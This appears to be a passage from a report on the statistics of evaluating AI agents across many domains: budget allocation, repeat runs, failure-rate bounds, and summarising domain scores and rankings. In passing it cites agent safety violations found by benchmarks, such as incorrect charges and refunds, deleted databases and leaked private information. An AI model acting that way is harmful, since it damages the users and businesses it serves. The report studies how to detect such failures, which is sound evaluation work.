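A wide range of choices works well, but the extremes are much worse. Halving or doubling the number of tasks per domain worsens precision by only about 0.3 points, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough.

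The best number of tasks per domain changes if the inputs are very different. If success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points between domains, with the same overall average, the formula would give ten tasks per domain. If a model generated environments so cheaply that a domain cost no more than a task, the formula would still give about five, whereas OmniaBench has a single multi-turn task in each narrow domain.

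A suite designed this way measures the overall average well but individual domains badly. Twenty-one tasks measure a domain's success rate only to within about ±21 points, so an agent that scored 60% on airline tasks could have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Getting within ten points would take about 90 tasks per domain, and 1,640 hours would then cover only seven domains.

### Where the assumptions break

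The variance formula treats the domains as a random sample of all the domains that matter. In practice, designers choose domains for which they can find experts, data or an existing grader, so the standard error of 3.2 points applies only to domains of that kind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that repeating an unrepresentative set of tasks doesn't make it representative.

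If a company's agent will work in exactly 20 domains and the company tests all of them, differences between domains add no uncertainty to the average, because the domains are the whole population rather than a sample. The standard error then falls to 2.3 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator should decide which one to estimate before calculating the margin of error.

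The detection formula assumes that runs are independent. Suppose 5% of the tasks in a domain always trigger a failure and the rest never do. Running 20 different tasks once each has a 64% chance of triggering the failure. Running four tasks five times each uses the same number of runs but has only a 19% chance. Runs can also be linked in other ways. In AISI's July 2026 tests, for example, agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

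Both formulas also count all failures equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to this practice, because returning an answer in the wrong format is trivial compared with deleting a production database. An evaluator can account for harm by choosing the split that minimises the expected damage from failures the test misses. Suppose two domains each have a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, and one failure does ten times as much damage as the other. With 200 runs, that split is 157 runs in the more dangerous domain and 43 in the other. If both failures occurred in only 1% of runs, all 200 should go to the more dangerous domain.

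### What repeat runs add

Repeating a task averages out the agent's luck on that task, but gives no information about tasks that aren't in the test. In Milletarì and Kundu's formula, the variance of a domain's average is (τ² + v/r)/n, where n is the number of tasks, τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks, v is the average run-to-run variance on a single task, and r is the number of runs per task. Adding runs per task reduces v/r but leaves τ² unchanged.

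Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. In about 80% of cases, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

Run-to-run variance made up about a quarter of the total for a typical model in that study. If the same were true within each domain of the 20-domain suite, running every task five times would add 1,680 runs and reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to 3.1. Agents that take dozens of steps probably vary more between runs than models that write one program at a low randomness setting, so repeats may reduce the standard error more for agents.

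Repeat runs can still be worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task, √((c_t/c_r)(v/τ²)), where c_r is the cost of a run. It has the same form as the formula for tasks per domain. With their variances, about eight runs per task are justified if a task costs 200 times as much as a run, and one is best if tasks and runs cost the same. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends more tasks with fewer runs each.

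If an evaluator treats five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results, the confidence interval will be too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that it should be about twice as wide for conclusions about new problems.

Some tasks need repeat runs much more than others. *ContractBench* (2026) tests how agents handle things that expire, such as access tokens and download links. It uses three runs per task because most results were identical across all three. Eight of the 33 tasks, mainly ones that depended on timing, accounted for most of the variation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers 2,160 runs on each of four tasks, repeated runs agreed much less often on a redshift-estimation task than on the other three.

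An evaluator can give every task a few runs and then send more to the tasks with mixed results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) develops a method that does this using a standard statistical rule, which allocates runs in proportion to each task's standard deviation. Under this rule, a task that the agent solves half the time would get about 2.3 times as many runs as one it solves 95% of the time. This improves the estimate of the average success rate but is a bad way to look for rare harm, because a task that the agent passes on its first few runs gets very few more, and the agent could still fail disastrously on the fiftieth.

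Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose running every task once and repeating a random subset. In their example, an evaluator plans five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but has the budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs, so a random quarter of the tasks get a second run. If the two results for a task rarely differ, the missing runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much. On recorded results from 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling for 15 of them, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals are for the score that all the planned runs would have given, so they don't cover uncertainty about new tasks.

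Repeating tasks makes the average more precise, and evaluators also need repeats to estimate pass^k. Measuring pass^5 on all 420 tasks of the 20-domain suite would take 2,100 runs. Running a random quarter of the tasks five times and the rest once would take 840. The pass^5 estimate would be less precise, but the evaluator would still learn whether the agent is consistent.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, or never, which helps decide where to spend more. If the agent never solves a task, the main need is for someone to read the trajectories and check for a fault in the test. If results are mixed, more runs can show how unreliable the agent is. The sorting is rough with few runs, since an agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time will pass five out of five runs about 59% of the time.

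### What a clean test allows one to claim

If n independent runs show no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all n runs less than 5% of the time.

If 200 runs produce no detected failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. If the grader detects only half of the failures, these limits double, so 200 runs support only a claim that the rate is below about 3%.

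If an agent completes 20 runs in each of ten domains without a failure, an evaluator can say that its average failure rate across those domains is below about 1.5%, but only that its rate in any one domain is below 14%. A company that plans to use the agent only for expense claims shouldn't rely on the 1.5% figure.

If a failure depends on the task, clean repeat runs are weaker evidence than clean runs on new tasks. Forty tasks run five times each can give 200 clean runs, but if each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the repeats add no evidence. The upper limit on the failure rate is then based on 40 tasks and is about 7%.

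### How evaluators divide their budgets

Evaluators who cover many domains tend to run each task once or a few times, while those who run each task many times usually use few tasks.

| Evaluation | Coverage | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine benchmarks | Usually one for each pairing of model and harness |
| ShellBench | 100 tasks | Three at each setting |
| *ContractBench* | 33 tasks | Three |
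| AISI's cyber ranges | Two ranges | Ten per model |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | Four tasks | 2,160 across all configurations |

How an organisation divides its budget often depends on its purpose. AISI wants to know whether a model can complete a serious attack, so it invests in a few long tasks in one domain. METR's tests of o3 concentrated on software and AI research. AI companies want to show a range of abilities when they release a model, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results from several existing agent benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is meant to compare models, so it covers many combinations of models, harnesses and benchmarks.

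Official guidance says little about how to divide a limited budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, presents the joint advice of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to balance the number of test items and repeat runs against cost, calculate how many items they need, and start with small runs. It does not say what to prioritise when money is short. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although it says many of the practices apply to them.

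The guidance recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model keep the final test items separate. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. In a domain with 21 tasks, that leaves only four to six for the final test. An evaluator who wants to tune the agent in every domain therefore needs many more tasks or fewer domains.

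NIST's guidance is also voluntary and still in draft. One draft, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers both language models and agents. According to Princeton University's comment, it treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeats to be a basic requirement and use five per task in their own work. A second draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), lets each organisation assemble a set of test events to suit its objectives.

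Zhou and colleagues want a precise average, so they recommend a pilot of two or three runs and then spending the rest of the money on new problems. The Princeton researchers' five runs serve a different purpose, which is to check whether an agent behaves the same way each time. A company that will let an agent act without supervision has more reason to follow the Princeton advice.

### Equal budgets for breadth and depth

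The most direct way to compare the two designs would be to test the same agents with each, on the same budget, and count the distinct failures each reveals. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it measures how reliably a test ranks models instead of counting failures.

An analysis of 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a statistical model to separate lasting differences between models from advantages that depended on the benchmark, task or harness. Its reliability score is the share of the variation in models' results that comes from lasting differences. With the same total number of tasks, the projected score was 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 when the tasks were spread over all nine.

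A model may happen to suit a particular benchmark or harness, and adding more tasks from the same benchmark and harness won't remove that advantage. Spreading the tasks across several benchmarks and harnesses averages it out. Each benchmark on the leaderboard had only two or three harnesses, so for the models and harnesses tested, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings within a benchmark by at most about 0.10.

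These figures are projections from the statistical model, and the comparison assumes that adding a benchmark uses no budget beyond its tasks. This assumption is reasonable for someone reusing working benchmarks, but much less so for someone who has to build environments and graders.

The result also doesn't show which design finds more failures. A failure that every model shares doesn't affect their ranking, so a test could rank models reliably and still miss it. The detection formula is a better guide to that question, but it depends on failure rates that the evaluator usually has to guess.

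### Predicting scores without running an agent

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts an agent's score from its answers to short questions, to avoid most of the cost of running the full benchmark. The paper estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while a typical question from a test of reasoning or instruction-following costs about a cent.

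The method starts with models that have already been tested on both the agent benchmark and a large pool of short questions. It selects 100 questions whose results track the agent scores, then fits a regression that predicts a model's agent score from its answers to those questions. Song and colleagues tested this with 14 models. They left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score.

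| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost less than 1% of a full evaluation, so they could help a developer decide which of many model versions to test in full. The predicted scores have the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, but they also rank the models least accurately there. The 14 models probably had similar scores on that benchmark, in which case predicting the average for every model would also have given a small error.

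PACE can't replace either a broad or a deep test for finding failures. It predicts a single score from short questions, and a model answering them can't edit the wrong file or charge the wrong card. The chosen questions may also differ from the agent's work. For SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of code repair, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles because they separated the strongest models well.

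The approach also depends on earlier full agent evaluations of the calibration models, and Song and colleagues expect larger errors for new models that are very different from the calibration models. Three of the four benchmarks involve software engineering, and all the agent results came from one harness, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for customer service or office tasks.

### A broad screen, then depth

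An evaluator can start with a few runs in every domain, then use the rest of the budget wherever the results suggest looking more closely.

In the earlier example, the evaluator has 200 runs to divide among ten domains, and a failure occurs in 5% of runs in one unknown domain. The evaluator first runs ten different tasks in each domain and holds back the other 100 runs. This screen has a 40% chance of revealing the failure. If it does, 100 more runs in that domain will produce an average of five more examples, enough to study how the failure happens and to measure its rate to within about four percentage points. If it doesn't, the evaluator spreads the remaining 100 runs evenly across the domains. The overall chance of seeing the failure is 64%, the same as if all 200 runs had been spread evenly from the start.

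The main risk is that the evaluator will investigate one interesting failure with runs that other domains need. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the evaluator should keep some of the reserve for domains where the screen found no failures. Holding back half the runs is only a rule of thumb, and a team that knows little about the domains might reasonably use more runs on the screen.

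Domains where a single failure could do serious damage should get deep testing regardless of the screening results. A failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in ten runs. A company whose agent handles payments should therefore reserve part of its testing budget for that domain at the start.

For the other domains, the evaluator needs to decide in advance what will trigger closer testing. One serious example of a broken rule, an unintended change or an unexpected mistake is enough, and finding it means reading all the trajectories, including the successful ones. This is a better trigger than a low score because ten runs measure a success rate only to within about 30 points. At the speed of Barke and colleagues' annotators, reading 100 trajectories takes 33 to 40 hours.

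The screen should also provide the inputs for the allocation formulas. The evaluator can record how long each domain and task took to build, and run some tasks two or three times to estimate the run-to-run variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a pilot this way on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In the 30-question pilot, differences between questions caused most of the variance, so the budget went to the remaining 170 questions before different prompts. The paper reports that reallocating the budget roughly halved the error.

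In the second stage, the evaluator first repeats the task that failed. If the agent fails every time, something about the task probably causes the failure, and the evaluator should write similar tasks that change one feature at a time. For example, if an airline agent charged the wrong card, the new tasks could vary the number of stored cards or whether the customer names one. If the agent fails only sometimes, the evaluator should run the same task more times to learn how often it fails and where the successful and failed trajectories diverge.

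The evaluator should estimate the failure rate from a fresh sample of ordinary tasks in the second stage, excluding the screening results and any tasks written to provoke the failure. The screening rate is too high in domains chosen because a failure appeared there. If the true rate is 5% and each domain gets ten runs, the domains where the failure appears during screening will show an average rate of 12.5%.

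## Reading averages, profiles and rankings

A multi-domain evaluation produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each domain, and most readers want it reduced to one number per model. This reduction loses little information if the models rank in the same order in every domain. The strongest argument against testing many domains is that the rankings are nearly the same across them.

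### The argument that one number is enough

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. On 6 July 2026, 96 model configurations (each a model at one level of reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and two later versions of τ-bench, resemble paid work. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

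The benchmarks mostly rank the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Zhu also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first component, accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, whereas in random data of the same size it would rarely account for more than 15%. The second component accounted for about 8%, well below the 13% that random data can reach, so the usual rule is to keep only the first. Someone who only wants to know which models are generally stronger could probably drop most of the twelve benchmarks and lose little information.

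However, "generally stronger" partly means "newer", since release date accounts for about half of the variance in the main factor. Scores could rise together because developers improve many separate skills at once, rather than because the benchmarks all measure one skill. Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis with three factors. The main factor then explained 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. With only 96 configurations, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

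Zhu then tested whether one number is enough. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them. If one number were enough, the three factors would predict no better than the average. For the four work-like benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks.

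The factors improved predictions only when Zhu used linear methods. With random forests and gradient boosting, which are built from decision trees, the factors made predictions worse for all four work-like benchmarks, and by a wider margin than they had helped the linear methods. The tree methods were also less accurate than the linear ones when using the plain average, and 96 configurations is very little data for them, so the linear result is probably more reliable.

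Part of the gain may come from similarities between the benchmarks, though. When Terminal-Bench is hidden, the other eleven still include a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks, and each τ-bench version also has a closely related benchmark among the rest. A three-factor model can give a closely related benchmark extra weight, which a plain average can't. Hiding all four work-like benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but Zhu didn't run it.

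### Why another study found almost no correlation

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found what looks like the opposite. For up to twelve models, they compared the base version's general scores, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, with the finished version's scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. The base version is the model before it is trained to follow instructions. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

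A narrow range of models can produce this result even if the two abilities are closely related. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models, and someone picks models whose scores on the first test have only a fraction u of the usual standard deviation. If the relationship is roughly linear, the correlation among those models is

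r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.79 and u = 0.25, r′ is about 0.31. If the true correlation is 0.31, a sample of twelve models would show a negative correlation about one time in six.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for why most of the correlations are negative. But the same few models appear in all the comparisons, so one unusual model can affect several at once. GLM-4.5, for example, scored below 80 on GSM8K and near the top on SWE-bench Verified. The models also went through further training between the two measurements, and developers may have differed greatly in how much of that work they devoted to agents.

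The two studies are therefore compatible. A general score separates strong models from weak ones across a wide range, but it is much less useful for picking the best agent from several strong, recent models, which is what buyers usually have to do. Scores from different agent benchmarks may still agree. For example, Qin and colleagues noticed that GLM-4.5 did well on software, command-line and customer-service tasks.

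Even if scores in two domains correlated perfectly, agents could fail in different ways in each. If each new model repaired more code and broke fewer airline rules, the two scores would rise together, but a code-repair test couldn't detect an agent refunding a ticket against the airline's policy. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to drop a domain from a ranking, but not from a search for failures.

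### AGORA's domain profiles

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, argue that a test in any one domain would misrank models. Their 362 questions cover eight collections of workplace documents, with 9,664 files in total. For each question, the agent uses command-line tools to find figures in several files of one collection, then calculates a single number that a program checks. One architecture question asks for the ratio of the growth rate of web use for finding a home or a builder in Japan to the growth rate of average home values in England.

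The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each domain for the five strongest of the eight models, with the number of questions in brackets. The other three models scored between 3% and 11% overall.

| Model | Agriculture (71) | Architecture (29) | Business (50) | Education (49) | Finance (39) | Health (34) | Law (35) | Technology (55) | All (362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
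| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | 69 | 72 | 59 | 41 | 65 | 51 | 49 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 59 | 38 | 49 | 54 | 53 | 63 | 62 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59 | 59 | 38 | 35 | 56 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 55 | 42 | 39 | 46 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 41 | 34 | 47 | 38 | 44 | 31 | 36 | 40.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score and also the widest gap between its best and worst domains, 31 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the strongest model is also the least even across domains. But the domains are so small that a model equally accurate in all eight would still show a gap of about 21 points on average by chance, and a gap of 31 or more somewhat less than one time in ten. Chance could easily explain the gaps of about 25 points for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, and about 16 for the two DeepSeek models.

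The evidence from changes in ranking is equally mixed. Guo and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtakes GPT-5.5 on Business, but the margin is two questions out of 50. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 in the same domain is 34 points, or 17 questions, which is about 3.6 standard errors. A lead that large is hard to attribute to chance, even if it is the largest of 80 possible comparisons between these five models.

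Gemini ranks first overall only because of its lead over GPT-5.5 in Business. In the other domains combined, each model answered 179 of 312 questions correctly.

The way Guo and colleagues selected questions may have exaggerated the gap, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is bad at business questions. Before the final test, they gave the candidate questions to GPT-5.5 and the two DeepSeek models and removed those that all three solved. These three models also appear in the ranking, and each lost only questions it had answered correctly.

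To check for bias, Guo and colleagues gave 102 of the removed questions to Gemini and GLM-5.1, which solved 92% and 95% of them. They conclude that the removed questions were easy for strong models in general. This is mostly right, but the filter affected the domains unevenly. It removed at least 24 questions each from agriculture, architecture, business and education, six from finance, and none from health, law or technology. Gemini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 in the four heavily filtered domains (132 to 103), but fewer in the other four (83 to 95).

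The filter probably explains only part of this pattern. Suppose 24 of the removed questions went back into Business, GPT-5.5 solved all of them again, and Gemini solved 23, as it did in the check. Gemini's lead would fall from 34 points to 22.

The harness could explain more of the gap. Guo and colleagues ran their main test in mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness, and repeated part of it in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 answered five of 13 business questions correctly (38%) in mini-swe-agent and ten (77%) in OpenHands. The sample is small, and GPT-5.5 also got seven right in mini-swe-agent when it could search all eight collections, which should have made the task harder. But in the UniACE experiments, changing the harness could reverse the order of two models. Guo and colleagues didn't run Gemini in OpenHands, so it's unknown whether Gemini's lead on Business would hold there.

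The trajectories suggest what the harness changed. Running out of context, turns, time or computing resources contributed to 89 of GPT-5.5's 164 wrong answers, but to at most four wrong answers for each DeepSeek model. A developer who saw only the scores, 55% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, might try to improve both models in the same way, even though GPT-5.5 mainly needed help finishing within its limits.

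The eight domains in AGORA also share the same tools, harness and type of answer, and differ mainly in their documents. Graduate researchers without professional training in these fields answered 82.5% of a sample of 40 questions correctly. If a domain needs its own tools, rules and standard of success, AGORA is closer to a single-domain benchmark of document search with eight datasets. A model with a low score on Law had trouble finding and combining figures in those legal documents, but the score is little evidence of whether it could advise a client.

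### Differences that domain scores miss

A table of success rates also leaves out how reliably an agent succeeds. Princeton University's *Key Findings* summarises a study that measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar amounts of computing and follow similar steps.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent copes with tool failures, changes in its environment and reworded instructions.
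- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident on the tasks that it goes on to solve.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violation is.

An agent can do well on one part of predictability and badly on the other. If it claims 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly but doesn't show which tasks it will fail. According to the Princeton researchers, recent models have become better at matching confidence to success, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they will fail has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

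An agent's reliability profile changes with the type of task. An agent that is reliable on open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and the reverse also happens. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately in structured environments and barely on open-ended tasks. A company whose customer-service agent has become more dependable can't assume the same of its research agent. *Key Findings* describes these patterns without scores, so it doesn't show how large the differences are.

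Some of these failures can occur only in certain domains. The most common safety violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which an agent can't make if its domain has no payments. Other apparent failures came from grading errors in the tests. When the researchers removed the affected tasks, safety and predictability improved for almost every agent.

Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, asked how much of an agent's uneven performance the domain explains in the first place. Their benchmark has 134 personal-assistant tasks in ten domains, built on 22 simulated services such as email and a calendar. They ran 17 agents three times on each task. For each agent, they then divided the variation in its scores between the task's domain and six features that make a task complex:

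- The agent must coordinate several services.
- Some of the data is already wrong or incomplete when the task begins.
- The user leaves part of the goal unstated.
- The agent must update stored knowledge without making it inconsistent.
- Conditions change during the run.
- The agent must check that an action worked after its earlier assumptions have failed.

| Agents, by overall score | Explained by domain | Explained by complexity | Explained by neither |
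|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

For the stronger agents, complexity explains scores better than domain does. The OmniaBench results seem similar, since most models' scores depended more on the form of the task than on its broad domain group.

Long and colleagues may still be overstating the effect of domain, because any set of labels will explain some variation by chance. If ten domains enter an ordinary regression as nine yes-or-no variables, with 134 tasks, meaningless labels would explain about 7% of the variation on average, which is most of the 9.6% for the top agents. Six meaningless features would explain about 4.5%, so the complexity result is better supported. It is still a correlation, however, and the people who labelled the tasks had built them around the complexity features.

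About two thirds or more of the variation comes from luck and from differences between tasks that no label describes, so neither explanation accounts for it. Even a precise average score in a domain is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on any particular task there.

The failures also show why an evaluator should check what led to an agent's rank. Claude Opus 4.8 came ninth of the 17 agents. Long and colleagues say that it and GLM-5.2 sometimes gathered the evidence and identified the right action, but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. The benchmark counts this as poor performance, but a company that wants a person to approve every message might prefer it.

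### Five ways to summarise the same table

Each way of summarizing a domain table measures something slightly different, and on AGORA the choice of summary determines which model ranks first. The figures below are calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | All questions | Mean of eight domains | Weighted by one company's use | Worst domain | Worst domain, adjusted for chance |
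|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4 | 59.1 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 38.0 | 52 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 34.7 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.9 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.1 | 39.7 | 35.9 | 31.4 | 40 |

An average over all questions weights each domain by its number of questions. In AGORA, agriculture gets about 20% of the weight and architecture 8%, which probably reflects how many good questions the team could produce in each domain rather than how much each matters. Averaging the eight domain scores instead gives each domain equal weight. This makes almost no difference to the overall score in AGORA, but it can matter a lot in a suite where one domain has ten times as many tasks as another.

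Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 4.4 points on the mean of the domains. Predicting which model would do better on other document collections requires treating these eight domains as a sample. The lead varies so much from domain to domain that its standard error is then about 5.7 points, larger than the lead. More questions in the same domains would do little to reduce that error, as the formula for a suite's variance implies.

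A company that knows what its agent will do can use a weighted mean, with each domain weighted by its expected share of the work. The table uses assumed shares of 50% finance, 30% law and 20% technology. With these weights, Gemini drops from first place to fourth, 12 points behind GPT-5.5. This is the most relevant average for that company, but it relies on only 129 of the 362 questions, and the standard error of the 12-point difference is about 7. The company should pay for more finance questions before it chooses.

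The lowest domain score is a useful summary when an agent must be acceptable in every domain. Gemini again ranks first on this measure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves ahead of GPT-5.5 by less than a point. Small samples make the score too low, because the worst domain is often just the one where chance lowered the result most. A model with a true accuracy of 59% in every domain would have a worst-domain score of about 49% on average. Adding domains lowers the expected minimum further, so worst-domain scores aren't comparable between suites with different numbers of domains.

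**Hierarchical estimates.** A statistical model can correct for this by pulling each domain score towards the model's average, with the strongest pull on the domains that have the fewest questions. In its simplest form, the estimate for a domain is

average + w × (domain score − average), where w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the model's true accuracy across domains, p is its overall accuracy and n is the number of questions in the domain. The evaluator estimates σ_b² by taking the variance of the observed domain scores and subtracting the variance expected from chance. For Gemini, chance accounts for about half of the observed variance. The adjustment raises its Finance score from 41% to 50% and lowers its Business score from 72% to 66%, which reduces the gap between them from 31 points to 16.

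The two DeepSeek models' scores vary less between domains than expected from chance alone, so the method sets σ_b² to zero and uses each model's average as its estimate for every domain. Each model may still be slightly better in some domains than in others, since 29 to 71 questions per domain are too few to detect small differences. A fuller version would analyse all the models together and allow for some domains being harder than others.

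Pulling extreme scores towards the average usually makes them more accurate overall, but it's dangerous in a safety test. If an agent deletes the wrong records in one domain and behaves well in nine others, this method will make the bad domain look better than it is. An evaluator looking for serious failures should use the raw counts.

Publishing the full profile of domain scores lets readers apply their own weights. But they are also likely to read meaning into gaps of two or three questions, so each score needs its number of tasks and a margin of error. For a domain with 39 questions and a score near 50%, the margin is about 16 points either way.

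How a benchmark scores repeated attempts can matter just as much. AGORA's table avoids this choice because it has one run per question. In LiveClawBench, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both solved 67.9% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but GPT-5.5 solved 53.7% in all three and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 32.8%, which would be too low for most unsupervised work.

Safety results are a poor fit for any of these averages. LiveClawBench scores its 12 safety tasks by subtracting points for violations from the points for completing the task. An agent that completes the task but leaks private information can get the same score as one that does half the task and leaks nothing. Kimi K2.7 Code, which had the best overall score, got 51.3 on the safety tasks, and GLM-5.1 got 59.5. With only 12 tasks, that difference could easily be chance, and the combined score doesn't show whether Kimi completed less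 or leaked more. Reporting completion and violations separately would show which it was.

### Diverse suites and fragile rankings

Adding domains that rank models differently can make the overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compared a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote on the models. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking moved in response to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding other models to the comparison.

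The models in that study are now old, but the effect is easy to reproduce on AGORA. When the five models are ranked in each domain and the ranks are averaged, Gemini comes first with 1.88 and GPT-5.5 second with 2.00. If three more versions of GLM-5.1 with identical scores are added, GPT-5.5 moves into first place with 2.75 and Gemini drops to second with 2.81, although neither model's scores have changed. GLM-5.1 beats Gemini in two domains and GPT-5.5 in only one, so each copy worsens Gemini's average rank more than GPT-5.5's. Real leaderboards often list several versions of the same model.

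Averaging scores instead of ranks prevents this, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But an average of scores depends on how each domain awards points. For example, if a mixed suite began giving partial credit on HarveyAI-Lab's legal tasks, legal work would have far more influence over the ranking.

Zhang and Hardt's result concerns whether a ranking survives trivial changes to the comparison, so it doesn't contradict the projection by Hardy and colleagues that breadth makes rankings more reliable. A broad suite can give a better overall picture even if such changes still easily alter the order of closely matched models.

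An evaluator can find which parts of a ranking are fragile by recalculating it with different weights, with each domain left out in turn, and with near-duplicate models removed. Models that swap places should share a rank. On AGORA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is last of the five models under every summary in the table, so its last place is robust for this harness and set of questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are level when the Business domain is left out, so they should share first place.
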